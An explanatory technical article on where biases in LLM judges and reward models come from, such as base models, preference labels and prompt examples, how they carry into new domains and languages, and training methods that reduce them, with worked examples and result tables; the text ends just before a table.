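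For the question about the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" had the highest score of the 85,517 tokens the two models share, and "Love" had the second lowest, above only a formatting marker. Christian and colleagues then compared ten models of up to 70 billion parameters, pairing each of seven Llama 3 models with each of three Gemma 2 models. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings, and the gap generally grew with model size.

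### Identical training, different base models

To isolate the effect of the base model, the team trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical settings. They used either the Skywork collection (about 77,000 pairs) or samples of 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from Unified Feedback, another public collection. They saved each model every 1,000 steps and used it to rank its whole vocabulary.

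On Skywork, the gap between the two models was widest at the start, and training narrowed it. The Gemma-based model raised agency words such as "choice" and lowered "neighbors" and "volunteers", while the Llama-based model raised "families" and lowered "accuracy". About a third of the way through training, the rankings settled and the gap stopped narrowing.

It took about 100,000 preference pairs to remove most of the gap between Llama and Gemma, and which collection the pairs came from made little difference. It isn't clear why more data helped. Every run made two passes over its data, so a larger sample also meant more training steps. Yet on Skywork the gap had stopped narrowing while the models were still seeing new pairs. 100,000 pairs can't be assumed to be enough, especially since that amount failed with a third base model. A reward model based on Qwen 2.5 3B favoured communion even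 more than the Gemma-based one. Its gap did not narrow at all during training on Skywork, and it remained even with the largest amount of data.

Two public reward models, one based on Gemma and the other on Llama, still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 preference pairs. Their developers used a method that preserves the base model's ability to generate text, which may also preserve its biases.

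These experiments show that the base model affects a reward model's scores even when the preference data are the same. They are weaker evidence about ordinary verdicts. "Freedom" and "love" are equally good answers to the question, so preferring one is not an error. Nobody has measured how often such a preference would change the choice between two full answers, though the 2025 study found similar themes in longer answers constructed to score highly. The team trained small models with low-rank adapters, so full fine-tuning might remove more of the bias. The controlled runs covered only two dimensions of value.

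Biases involving lists, length and statements of identity seem to come more from the data, because they changed when researchers changed the training pairs. One untested explanation that fits both sets of results is that the base model matters most where the labels provide little information. For example, almost every preference pair contains two answers of different lengths, but few require a choice between freedom and love.

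A base model's bias can also reach a different judge through preference data. ArmoRM, the reward model that labelled most of the Skywork collection, is built on Llama and was one of the ten public models in the study. If it shares the Llama family's lean towards agency, its labels could pass that lean on to a judge built on Gemma. An audit would then correctly find the bias in the labels, even though the bias began in Llama's pretraining.

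Switching to another base model can also raise accuracy. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) trained 40 base models on the same preference data. The best beat the most common choice, a Llama 3 model of similar size, by 3 to 14%. That is a good reason to switch, but the study measured only accuracy, so a developer who switches because of it could exchange one set of biases for another without noticing.

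### Examples in the prompt

A generative judge can also pick up a bias from its prompt, without any training. Developers often include a few worked examples, each with an answer and the correct verdict. *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) showed that GPT-3 tends to repeat the label that is most common among the examples in its prompt, or one that appears near the end.

Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, tested whether this happens to judges. One model answered questions about videos, and Llama 3.1 8B, prompted as a judge, compared each answer with a reference answer and accepted or rejected it. The researchers varied how many of the four examples in the judge's prompt were acceptances. The judge assessed the same answers each time, 200 from each of two test sets, NExT-QA and MSVD-QA. Two people also judged every answer, and another language model settled their disagreements.

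| Accepted : rejected examples | Judge accepts, NExT-QA | Judge accepts, MSVD-QA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 3 | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| 2 : 2 (first set) | 55.5% | 61.5% |
| 2 : 2 (second set) | 55.0% | 66.0% |
| 3 : 1 | 86.0% | 83.0% |
| *Human consensus* | *56.5%* | *63.5%* |

When three of the four examples in the prompt were acceptances, the judge's acceptance rate rose to 29.5 points above the human consensus on one test set and 19.5 points above it on the other. Using three rejections out of four did not lower the rate. Since the judge evaluated the same answers each time, the change must come from the examples.

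A matching acceptance rate does not mean that the judge was accurate. With the first balanced set, it wrongly accepted 40 of the NExT-QA answers and wrongly rejected 42, so the errors nearly cancelled out. With mostly accepting examples, it made 73 errors instead of 82, but 66 of them were wrong acceptances. Switching to those examples would therefore show a large gain for an unchanged model on a benchmark that reports the share of accepted answers.

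The researchers suggest that the effect is one-sided because the judge already has a lean towards acceptance that rejecting examples must first overcome. Other judges do lean this way. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), 14 language models checked feedback on faulty student programs, and most accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. The explanation fits the video judge less well, because with balanced examples it accepted answers about as often as people did. Another possibility is that many of the rejected answers were close calls and few of the accepted ones were. The judge's probabilities for "Yes" and "No" would help settle this, but the team did not record them.

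The evidence for the asymmetry also comes from one set of examples in each direction, and the two sets had different mixes of question types. Prompts with a single example weakly support the direction of the effect. Acceptance rates averaged 5 to 7 points higher with an accepting example than with a rejecting one, but they varied by up to 18 points from one example to another, so the choice of example can matter more than its verdict.

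Other work shows that a prompt can make a judge too harsh or too generous. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) tested language models as exam graders. On a computer vision exam marked out of 35, a short instruction to be a strict grader caused 14 of 17 open models either to have an average error of at least 8 marks or to stop grading altogether. On a second exam, the same instruction made ten models worse but improved seven that had been too generous. *Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring* (2026) found that giving a model only high-scoring examples made its overestimates worse. A combination of one low-, one medium- and one high-scoring example worked best. With four or more examples, the model's scores leaned heavily towards the last example's score.

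Ahmad and colleagues recommend balancing the verdicts in the examples and averaging results over several sets of examples. They also suggest contextual calibration, a method from *Calibrate Before Use*, though they did not test it on their judge. The method replaces the input with a meaningless placeholder such as "N/A", measures which label the model still favours, and corrects for that preference.

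Fine-tuned judges may be less exposed to bias from the prompt. In the exam study, light fine-tuning on about 3,900 graded examples made five small models almost insensitive to harsh instructions, which then changed their average error by at most 0.32 marks. A reward model's input usually contains no worked examples, but the prompt for the teacher model that labels its training data may contain them, and a lopsided prompt would then bias the labels.

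### Telling the origins apart

A judge's biases can come from several of these sources, and a developer can't tell from the verdicts alone which source caused a given bias. To find out, the developer has to vary one source at a time and measure whether the bias changes.

| Origin | Evidence that identifies it | Remedy it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | The bias changes when only the labels, or the weights of the pairs, change | Rebalance, reweight or relabel the pairs |
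| Teacher model | Judges with the same base model and the same answers to learn from differ according to who supplied the labels and feedback | Change the teacher, or use a second model to filter its labels and rewrite its feedback |
| Base model | Judges with identical data and settings differ by base model, and the difference exists before training | Choose another base model, or add preference pairs that counter the bias |
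| Prompt | Verdicts on the same answers change with the examples or instructions | Balance the examples, average over several sets, or calibrate the verdicts |

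## Why an inherited bias does more damage in a new domain

A judge keeps its biases when a developer uses it in a new domain, and the same bias can then cause many more wrong verdicts. Suppose a judge measures quality perfectly but adds 0.64 to the score of any list, the bonus that fits annotators who choose lists 65.5% of the time. A developer uses it to compare mathematical proofs, where layout doesn't affect merit. Of 1,000 pairs of proofs, 400 compare a list with prose. The true gap in quality is 0.5 in half of these 400 pairs and 1.5 in the other half, and at each gap size the list is better as often as the prose.

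| Better answer | True gap | Pairs | Judge's score for list minus prose | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List | 1.5 | 100 | +2.14 | Right |
| List | 0.5 | 100 | +1.14 | Right |
| Prose | 0.5 | 100 | +0.14 | Wrong |
| Prose | 1.5 | 100 | −0.86 | Right |

The judge is right on 90% of all pairs and 75% of the mixed ones, and all 100 errors favour lists. Suppose one chatbot wrote all the lists and another wrote all the prose. The two chatbots are equally good, but the judge picks the first in 300 of the 400 mixed pairs. A judge that made its 100 errors at random among the mixed pairs would be just as accurate, but would give each chatbot about half the wins.

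A test in the source domain could easily miss this. In pairs like the 100 the judge gets wrong, the annotators whose taste it learned would choose the list slightly more than half the time. If enough of them voted on each pair, the majority would choose the list every time, and the judge would score 100%.

The number of errors is

errors = N × m × w × c,

where N is the number of pairs, m is the share in which only one answer is a list, w is the share of those in which the prose is better, and c is the share of *those* in which it is better by less than the bonus. Here that is 1,000 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 100. If lists were the better answer in three quarters of the mixed pairs, there would be only 50 errors. If prose were better in three quarters, there would be 150. And if the two sides were evenly matched but every gap was 0.5, there would be 200. The bonus is 0.64 throughout.

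### Four things that can change

**The prompts and answers may change.** A judge trained on answers from 2024 chatbots may have to assess answers from 2026 chatbots, which might use more lists or be closer to one another in quality. A developer can detect much of this change by counting lists and measuring lengths in unlabelled data from the new domain, but these measurements don't show the true gaps in quality.

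The standard for a good answer can change between domains. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) deals mainly with the criminal law of Victoria, Australia. Its reward models should prefer an answer that legal sources support to one that is only plausible, and sometimes the right response is to decline to answer. A judge trained on general chat might well prefer the fuller answer. For clinicians, detail that would be padding elsewhere may be part of a good answer. In *MedArena* (2026), clinicians asked their own questions, compared two models' answers, and cited depth, detail and clarity more often than factual accuracy when explaining their choices. A new standard can't be learned from unlabelled answers, so someone has to write it down or label examples.

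The link between a spurious feature and quality can differ between kinds of task. *LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,331 pairs of answers to Chinese legal tasks, with labels that human annotators verified. On questions of legal knowledge, the chosen answers were on average only 3% longer than the rejected ones. On decision tasks, such as predicting a sentence, they were 88% longer. A judge that learned to trust length on the decision tasks would get little help from it on the knowledge questions. Unlabelled data would show how long the answers are, but not whether the longer ones are better.

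The task format may change in the new domain. A developer may ask a judge that learned to pick between two answers to grade them one at a time, or may give it a correct answer for comparison when it never had one in training. The developer can see this change from the task itself, before anyone collects labels.

A developer can also build counterfactual pairs from unlabelled target answers. These pairs measure how strongly the judge favours lists in the new domain, but not how often the list is the worse answer (w in the formula).

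### Fine-tuned judges as narrow classifiers

*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* provided early evidence that fine-tuned judges generalize poorly. It argued that fine-tuning had turned them into task-specific classifiers, which sort one kind of input well and can do little else. The study ran four judges on one another's test sets. JudgeLM and PandaLM had been trained to compare two answers, Prometheus to grade a single answer, and Auto-J to do both. The table gives accuracy for the comparison tests and correlation with the reference grades for the grading test.

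| Judge | JudgeLM's test (comparison) | PandaLM's test (comparison) | Prometheus's test (grading) |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM | 82.4% | 68.2% | 0.40 |
| PandaLM | 66.4% | 69.0% | 0.42 |
| Auto-J | 77.8% | 72.2% | 0.61 |
| Prometheus | 24.6% | 29.0% | 0.86 |
| GPT-4, prompted | 84.2% | 75.8% | 0.74 |

Judges fail worst when the format changes. Prometheus's accuracy on JudgeLM's test rose from 24.6% to 54.2% when it graded each answer separately and the researchers compared the grades, so much of its low score came from the unfamiliar format. Changing the dataset but not the format did less harm, and sometimes none. Auto-J beat PandaLM on PandaLM's own test, and JudgeLM nearly matched it.

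The researchers then trained DeBERTa, a text classifier about one-twentieth the size of a 7-billion-parameter judge, on each judge's data. It came close to the released judges or beat them on three of the four test sets (for instance, 81.3% against 82.4% for JudgeLM). On Auto-J's test it scored 31.7% against 53.6%, possibly because many of the texts exceeded its input limit. Three models with different designs, all trained on JudgeLM's data, also agreed with one another much more than with GPT-4. Within the source domain, then, the training data seem to determine most verdicts, and a large language model's wider abilities add little.

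A judge would need those abilities to follow a new standard. The study tested whether Auto-J could spot made-up answers to questions when its prompt asked specifically about factual accuracy. It was right 58.3% of the time, compared with 59.6% with its ordinary prompt, so rewriting the instructions apparently made no difference.

The study also measured bias using pairs in which the wrong answer looks better, for example because it is more fluent or longer. On four such sets, the fine-tuned judges were right 16.5% to 46.8% of the time, worse than guessing, while GPT-4 was right 64% to 77%. This shows that the judges were strongly biased outside their source domain, but it can't show that the bias grew, because the researchers ran no matching test within that domain.

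The judges in this study date from 2023, and judges may not have to be this narrow. Zhou and colleagues likewise found on the benchmark JudgeBiasBench that irrelevant cues sway fine-tuned generative judges more than prompted general models. However, the second Skywork series of reward models was stable across several types of bias.

### Unexpected reference answers

In *JudgeLM*, Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023) studied one change of format in isolation, the presence or absence of a reference answer. They trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter judge on 3,500 examples labelled by GPT-4, either with a reference answer for each question or without one, and tested each version in both formats. The judge saw every test pair in both orders. In the table, the lean towards the first answer is the share of pairs in which swapping the order reveals a preference for whichever answer comes first, minus the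 share in which it reveals a preference for whichever comes second.

| References in training | References in test | Agreement with GPT-4 | Lean towards first answer (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 75.9% | 13.1 |
| No | Yes | 73.1% | 26.6 |
| Yes | Yes | 80.2% | 4.3 |
| Yes | No | 75.7% | 15.2 |

The judge trained without references did worse when given them, even though they added information. Its agreement with GPT-4 fell by less than three points, but its position bias doubled. A developer who checked only agreement would have underestimated the damage.

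The team reports that the opposite mismatch is equally harmful and calls both "format bias", but its results support this less well. The judge trained with references fell from 80.2% to 75.7% when tested without them, but a judge trained without references scored only 75.9% on the same test, so most of the loss probably comes from having less information rather than from an unfamiliar format. A judge trained on a random mixture of both formats did at least as well as the matched judge in each (76.9% without references and 80.4% with them).

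### Newer models and new questions

In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied how a judge's performance changes as the models it assesses improve. They divided the models that wrote the answers into an older, weaker group and a newer, stronger one. On DeepScaleR, a collection of olympiad-style mathematics problems, the older models' average accuracy per attempt was 17 to 26%, and the newer models' was 42 to 50%. They also used MMLU-Pro, which has multiple-choice questions in 14 fields, including law and psychology. Each pair of answers had one right and one wrong answer from the same model.

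The team fine-tuned each of three base models (Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Mistral 24B) in three ways: training it to imitate correct verdicts and reasoning from GPT-4o, using DPO to teach it to prefer GPT-4o's correct judgments to its incorrect ones, and combining the two. The paper reports scores for nine judges trained on older answers for mathematics and six for MMLU-Pro, where it covers only the two Mistral-family base models. A verdict counted as correct only if the judge picked the right answer in both orders, so guessing would score about 25%.

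The table shows changes in accuracy, in percentage points. The last column gives the same comparison for the base models before any judge training.

| Change | Mathematics | MMLU-Pro | Mathematics, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge trained on older answers moves to newer ones | −0.9 to −6.2 | −0.1 to −1.8 | −2.7 to −4.7 |
| Judge trained on newer answers replaces it, tested on newer ones | +0.3 to +7.6 | +1.3 to +4.4 | – |
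| Same replacement, tested on older answers | −3.3 to +2.1 | −0.2 to +1.4 | – |
| Judge moves from training questions to new ones | +0.6 to −10.2 | −1.1 to −4.5 | +0.4 to −1.7 |

Every judge trained on older answers did worse on newer ones, and Singh and colleagues conclude that judges are not future-proof. Each test used about 2,500 pairs, so a single drop of a point or two could be chance, but chance is very unlikely to explain drops in all 15 comparisons.

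The untrained models' results complicate that conclusion. On mathematics, the trained judges lost 3.6 points on average when they moved to newer answers, and the untrained base models lost 3.5. The newer models' answers are probably harder to judge, perhaps because their mistakes are less obvious. Training on older answers did not make the judges more dependent on them. Ministral's accuracy, for example, rose by about 23 points on older answers after DPO and by about 26 on newer ones.

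The choice of training answers does matter, though. Judges trained on newer answers scored an average of 1.6 points higher on newer answers than on older ones, reversing the usual gap. Retraining therefore helps, and it lowers scores on older answers only slightly.

On new mathematics questions, however, the trained judges lost 4.9 points on average, while the untrained models lost 0.3, so the training itself must be responsible. The 24-billion-parameter judge trained on newer answers with the combined method had the largest drop. It was right on 81.3% of new answers to questions from its training set, but on 71.1% of answers to new questions. A plausible reason is that it had learned the solutions to particular problems. A test set that reuses training questions will therefore overstate a judge's accuracy on new questions, even if all the answers are new.

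The team also tried continual training, in which a judge that has already learned from older answers gets a further, shorter round on newer ones. They did this only for mathematics and only with DPO. On newer answers to new questions, the results were:

| Base model | Trained on older answers | Then continued on newer | Trained on newer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.9% | 37.2% | 40.9% |
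| Ministral 8B | 54.9% | 54.8% | 59.2% |
| Mistral 24B | 65.4% | 66.1% | 69.7% |

In these scores, continual training leaves the two Mistral-family models about four points behind training from the start on the newer answers, although according to the paper it almost removes that gap. Continual training recovered nearly half of the available gain for Llama and little or none for the others. It changed accuracy on older answers by between +0.7 and −1.7 points. The extra round made only one pass over the newer answers, while the judges trained on them from the start had three, so a longer round might do better.

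This is evidence about accuracy, but it is weak evidence about inherited bias, because the scoring rule cannot distinguish a judge that became more sensitive to the order of the answers from one that became worse at mathematics. The team also deliberately took both answers in each pair from the same model, so that judges could not learn to rely on differences in style between models. In ordinary use, a judge often compares answers from different models, and a learned preference for one style could do much more harm.

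### Law and medicine

The main results in Huang and colleagues' legal study are also accuracies. Claude Opus 4.7, prompted as a judge, was right on 86.9% of pairs, while the best fine-tuned judge reached 78.3%. The team concludes that general preferences hardly transfer to law. But Claude is a frontier model and the best fine-tuned judges have 8 billion parameters, so part of that gap must be due to general ability. It is fairer to compare each reward model with a prompted model of the same size and family:

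| Base model | Prompted | Skywork-V2 reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 75.7% | 78.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.4% | 70.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 56.2% | 71.4% |

Training on general preferences improved accuracy on law in all three cases. It did not improve the accuracy of an earlier Skywork reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B, which was trained on a far smaller dataset and scored 67.0%.

Training on about 39,000 legal pairs, which GPT-5.2 had scored against reference answers, gave uneven results. A generative judge based on Qwen3 8B improved from 75.7% to 79.0%, but a reward model with the same base reached only 73.0%. With the older Qwen2.5 7B, which scored 65.8% when prompted, both kinds of judge improved, the reward model more so.

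For medicine, *Med-RewardBench* (2025) uses 1,026 cases with medical images to test how well judges agree with experts, which again measures accuracy. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* does measure a bias on medical answers, but its eight judges are all general models that the researchers prompted, so it can't show what happens to a fine-tuned judge that moves into medicine.

A direct test would measure one judge's known inherited bias, such as a preference for lists, on counterfactual pairs from both its source domain and the new one. None of these studies did this. The closest evidence comes from work on other languages.

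### Bias in other languages

In *Lost in Translation*, Laskar, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested judges that assess answers about images, using the same pairs in 25 languages. One of the judges, LLaVA-Critic-7B, was fine-tuned for judging. On the more general of the two test sets, its accuracy was close to 50% in almost every language, including English (50.1%), so translation was not the main reason for its failure. Its position bias varied much more across languages than its accuracy did. The gap in accuracy between the two orders of the answers averaged 15.8 points, with a standard deviation across languages of about 13 points, the largest of any open model in the study. The standard deviation of its accuracy was less than two points. Among the prompted judges, position bias was generally higher outside English and nearly doubled in two model families.

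Bias doesn't always grow with distance from English. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve prompted judges with human annotators in seven languages. When the annotators considered two answers equally good, the judges chose the longer one 53.6% of the time in Yoruba and 79.4% of the time in Spanish. The Spanish figure is imprecise because it comes from at most 86 comparisons, but a developer still can't assume that length bias will be worst in the language with the least training data.

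A judge can also develop a bias in a new language without losing accuracy. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) gave four reward models and four generative judges the same prompts and answers in 23 languages. Scores were highest in languages such as Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic, and lowest in English and several other Western European languages. For the reward models, the rank correlation between a language's average score and its share of web text was −0.81.

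When the scores of both answers shift by the same amount, the same answer still wins, so accuracy on pairs often stayed above 90%. The shift matters when a developer uses the judge as a filter with one cutoff for every language. Under one such cutoff, a Skywork reward model accepted 23% of English answers and 67% of Ukrainian ones in a set of safety tests. One prompt asked why free speech leads to hate speech. A bad answer that accepted the premise scored −4.51 in English, so the filter removed it, but the Ukrainian translation scored +3.57 and passed.

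The researchers found that scores tended to be higher where the base model was less certain about the text, but language still affected scores after they allowed for this. They did not examine the preference labels, so the bias may not be inherited. A test in one language would not reveal the bias, and a test of accuracy on pairs would miss it even across all 23 languages.

Even a correction for bias can fail on new data. Fein and colleagues adjusted reward models' scores to remove the effect of length, then applied the adjustment to data they had not used to build it. For one model, the correlation between length and reward rose from 0.369 to 0.441.

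## Changing the training data or the training objective

Adjusting a finished judge's scores doesn't change its preferences. A developer can instead try to train away a preference for a spurious feature. One way is to change the data until the feature no longer predicts the label. Another is to change the training objective so that the judge can't use the feature even when it still predicts the label.

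Changing the data assumes that an answer can be rewritten to add the feature without changing its quality, and usually that the developer knows which feature to target. Changing the objective assumes that the model's internal representation of an answer can be separated into quality and everything else. Both approaches assume that the feature is irrelevant wherever the judge will be used. For example, a judge that has learned to ignore comments in code may be better at checking whether programs work but worse at grading their style.

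### One pair through counterfactual augmentation

Counterfactual augmentation adds preference pairs in which the worse answer has the feature. Bharadwaj and colleagues tried it on the four reward models whose biases they had measured. Applied to the question about the South African president, with lists as the target, their procedure runs as follows:

1. Find a pair in which neither answer has the feature. "Jacob Zuma" and the longer answer naming Cyril Ramaphosa are both prose, so this pair qualifies.
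2. Have a language model rewrite the rejected answer to add the feature and change nothing else. The result might be "1. Country: South Africa. 2. Office: president. 3. Holder: Jacob Zuma."
3. Keep the chosen answer and the label. In the new pair, the Ramaphosa answer in prose beats the Zuma answer in a list.

Suppose the judge scores the two original answers 1.2 and 0.4, as in the earlier example, and adds 0.64 for a list. Formatting the lower-scored answer as a list cuts the margin from 0.8 to 0.16 and raises the loss from 0.37 to 0.62, so the new pair produces a stronger correction. Training can reduce the loss by lowering the bonus for lists or by giving more weight to naming the right president, and the label doesn't determine which of these changes occurs.

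The team used GPT-4o to rewrite examples from the Skywork collection, making 500 to 1,000 new pairs for each feature. They then fine-tuned a separate version of each reward model to reduce its bias on each feature. For lists and jargon, they mixed in 250 ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena. Averaged over the five features, the miscalibration rate fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

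| Feature | Change in skew rate | Change in miscalibration rate | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.8 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.1 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Lists | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |

Only the improvements on vagueness and jargon are clearly larger than chance would explain. On length, the judges picked the longer version 15 points less often but disagreed with people almost as much as before, so they were not much better at telling when people would want the longer answer.

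Miscalibration rose from 12.6% to 17.3% on lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% on sycophancy. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection. The original judges already picked lists about as often as people did, and flattering answers slightly less often, so penalising these features moved the judges away from people's choices. The rises are small enough to be chance, but they are in the direction expected from overcorrection.

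Counterfactual augmentation is likely to overcorrect because it always puts the feature on the losing answer, which creates a link in the opposite direction. Random prefixes, the remedy tried for identity bias, don't create such a link. Adding the right number of counterfactual pairs could balance the original data. If lists win 65.5 of every 100 pairs in which only one answer has a list, adding 31 pairs in which the list loses makes the count even, and the one-feature model's bonus falls to zero. But Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tuned finished models mostly or entirely on the new pairs, so the original data could not balance them. A developer should therefore measure how often people prefer a feature, and augment only if the judge prefers it more often than they do.

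One round of training can address several features at once. A model trained on 500 pairs each for length, jargon and vagueness picked the response with more jargon in just over 23% of pairs, close to the human rate of 20.9%. It picked the longer response in 45.2%, still well above the human rate of 33.7%. Its accuracy on RewardBench fell by about 0.9%.

### Polished mistakes

Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024), in *OffsetBias*, had already trained judges on attractive wrong answers. They first asked GPT-4 to write wrong answers with a particular bias, but found it hard to make these difficult enough. So they asked for errors instead and relied on GPT-4's usual polish to make the answers attractive. They used two methods:

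- **Off-topic answers.** GPT-4 turned the question into a similar but different one, then answered the new question. The chosen answer was a plainer reply to the original question, from a weaker model or the source dataset.
- **Erroneous answers.** GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus wrote a plausible answer with a deliberate fault. One example describes the kookaburra accurately, except that it calls the bird native to Korea.

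The team discarded pairs that two existing judges both got right, and 8,504 pairs remained after all filtering. They trained a reward model on these pairs and some of the data used to train FsfairX, an existing reward model, then merged the two models' weights. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 85.8% to 89.8%, with the largest gain on hard chat questions (65.1% to 80.7%). But accuracy fell from 91.7% to 58.3% on questions where the wrong answer repeats familiar knowledge, although that test has only 12 distinct questions.

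Park and colleagues warn that a collection of counterexamples introduces a bias in the opposite direction, and recommend it only as a supplement to other data. GPT-4 wrote 88% of the rejected answers, so a judge could learn to penalize GPT-4's style. This might offset the teacher preference bias that AGDe-Judge targets, but it could also make the judge underrate GPT-4's good answers.

### Answers borrowed from other prompts

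*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) tries to remove spurious features without naming them. In its causal diagram, the prompt and the two answers determine S, how well each answer meets the prompt. The answers alone determine A, which covers anything that doesn't depend on the prompt, such as length or bold text. S affects the preference label, and the problem is to make sure that A doesn't. Ordinary preference data can't always show whether A affects the label. If the better answer is always the longer one, the labels are the same whether annotators reward quality or length.

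The remedy is to mix answers across prompts. For each prompt, the developer takes both answers from each of two other randomly chosen prompts and labels the resulting pairs by rule. An answer written for the prompt beats one taken from another prompt, and two answers taken from other prompts tie. For the question about the South African president, even "Jacob Zuma" beats a numbered pancake recipe, and the numbered recipe ties with one written in prose.

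Each prompt yields 14 new pairs, eight with one borrowed answer and six with two. Across all these pairs, a list wins about as often as it loses, so formatting no longer helps predict the label.

The paper argues that training on the new pairs removes the arrow from A to the label. In the one-feature model, the new pairs only weaken it, because the original pairs are still in the data. The team started with 700,000 pairs and ended with 2.4 million. Suppose pairs that contain one list make up the same share of the original and new data, and the list wins 65.5% of them in the original data and 50% in the new. The overall rate is then 54.5%, and the bonus for lists falls from 0.64 to 0.18. The real reduction may be larger, because the team kept only new pairs on which an ordinary judge's prediction was far off, and spurious features may have misled the judge on many of these.

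A full-sized judge could also keep its bias because every new pair contains at least one off-topic answer. It could learn to ignore formatting in those pairs and still use it when both answers are on topic.

The method improved accuracy on some kinds of question and reduced it on others. A 9-billion-parameter Gemma judge improved from 80.61% to 84.15% on RewardBench. Its accuracy rose from 51.54% to 65.57% on hard chat questions but fell from 94.58% to 90.62% on reasoning. A chatbot trained on the new judge's preferences wrote answers averaging 1,723 characters, compared with 2,416 for one trained on the ordinary judge's preferences.

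### Finding the features automatically

Counterfactual augmentation can't target a bias nobody has thought of. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu et al., 2026) trains a second language model to propose candidate biases. This explainer reads a prompt and two answers that a reward model has scored, then describes behaviours that might explain why one scored higher.

The explainer first learns to imitate explanations from GPT-4o. The researchers then test its proposals on the reward model. Another language model adds the proposed behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. A proposal passes if the lower-scoring answer's score rises and the higher-scoring answer's score falls. In one case, the prompt asked why cattle can fly, and the proposed behaviour was answering the question directly. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of the weaker answer raised its score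 from 0.30 to 3.03. The explainer then trains by DPO on pairs of proposals, with those that pass as the chosen answers and the others as the rejected ones.

With FsfairX as the reward model, 48.4% of the explanations proposed by a 4-billion-parameter explainer passed both tests, compared with 35.6% of those proposed by GPT-4o.

The team used 50 pairs scored by another reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, to identify six possible biases: padding, polished language, repeating the user's details, broadening the scope, assertive wording and precise statements of uncertainty. Such statements of uncertainty could be a bias when the figures have no basis, but they could be the most useful part of a medical forecast. The explainer finds what raises the score but doesn't determine whether it should, so the team used GPT-5.5 to make that judgment.

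The rest is counterfactual augmentation, in which GPT-4o adds a suspect behaviour to rejected answers from the Skywork collection and the reward model trains on the results. For comparison, He and colleagues also trained each reward model on an equal amount of ordinary preference data, which the Bharadwaj study did not do. The table gives scores on two benchmarks that measure resistance to misleading features.

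| Reward model | RewardHackBench: before | Ordinary data | Targeted data | JudgeBiasBench: before | Ordinary data | Targeted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 | 62.6 | 65.1 | 70.4 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 | 69.0 | 70.1 | 74.5 |
| Skywork-V2, 1.7B | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 | 75.8 | 76.4 | 76.6 |

On RewardHackBench, ordinary data alone produced 60 to 70% of the improvement. On JudgeBiasBench, most of the gain for the two weaker models came from targeting. The strongest model gained about one point on each benchmark, and targeting accounted for less than half of that. Without a control trained on ordinary data, a developer could easily mistake the effect of extra training for the effect of a debiasing method.

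### Training against twelve biases

JudgeBiasBench comes from Zhou and colleagues, who also developed a training method to go with it. The benchmark covers twelve biases in four groups:

- **Surface qualities:** length, citing authorities, attractive formatting, assertiveness, sycophancy, emotional tone and concrete detail.
- **Context:** a claim that most people prefer one answer, and a phrase such as "wait, let me think" between the two answers.
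- **Presentation:** the order of the answers.
- **Identity:** statements of gender and race.

For each surface quality, a Gemini model rewrites pairs from HelpSteer3-Preference, adding the quality to the rejected answer and removing it from the chosen one. A stronger Gemini model then discards a pair if the rejected answer has become the better one.

The benchmark's metric, the bias sensitivity rate, counts only verdicts that were right before the change:

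rate = (right before, wrong after) / (right before).

If a judge is right on 80 of 100 original pairs and the added feature makes 20 of those verdicts wrong, the rate is 25%. The rate excludes pairs the judge already got wrong, so it separates bias from error better than accuracy does. But it ignores verdicts that change from wrong to right. For one Skywork-V2 reward model, 288 verdicts became wrong and 243 became right, a difference that could be due to chance. Its rate was 11.4%, so a rate of around 10% may mostly reflect unstable verdicts rather than bias.

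GPT-4o writes extra rejected answers for the training data that contain subtle errors and emphasise one of the surface or identity features. For the other biases, the researchers change the context or the order of the answers. GPT-4o then checks whether the chosen answer is still better, and the researchers remove the 11.9% of examples that fail. Two doctoral students reviewed 100 of the remaining examples and found that 87 had the intended feature and that the chosen answer was still better in 96.

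A generative judge first learns to imitate GPT-4o's explanations, using only 100 for each bias. It then trains on the labels through reinforcement learning, with a half-point penalty for a badly formatted verdict.

Reward models use contrastive learning, which compares the chosen answer with all the rejected ones at once. If s is the chosen answer's score and s₁, s₂, … are the rejected answers' scores, the loss is

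−ln [ e^(s/τ) / (e^(s/τ) + e^(s₁/τ) + e^(s₂/τ) + …) ],

where τ sets how sharply the loss concentrates on the closest rivals. With one rejected answer and τ = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry loss. The team used τ = 0.5. With the Ramaphosa answer at 1.2, the plain Zuma answer at 0.4 and its list version at 1.04, training pushes the list version down about 3.6 times as hard as the plain one.

The table shows results for judges based on Qwen2.5 7B. "Hinge" is a more standard loss that stops correcting once the chosen answer leads by a set margin.

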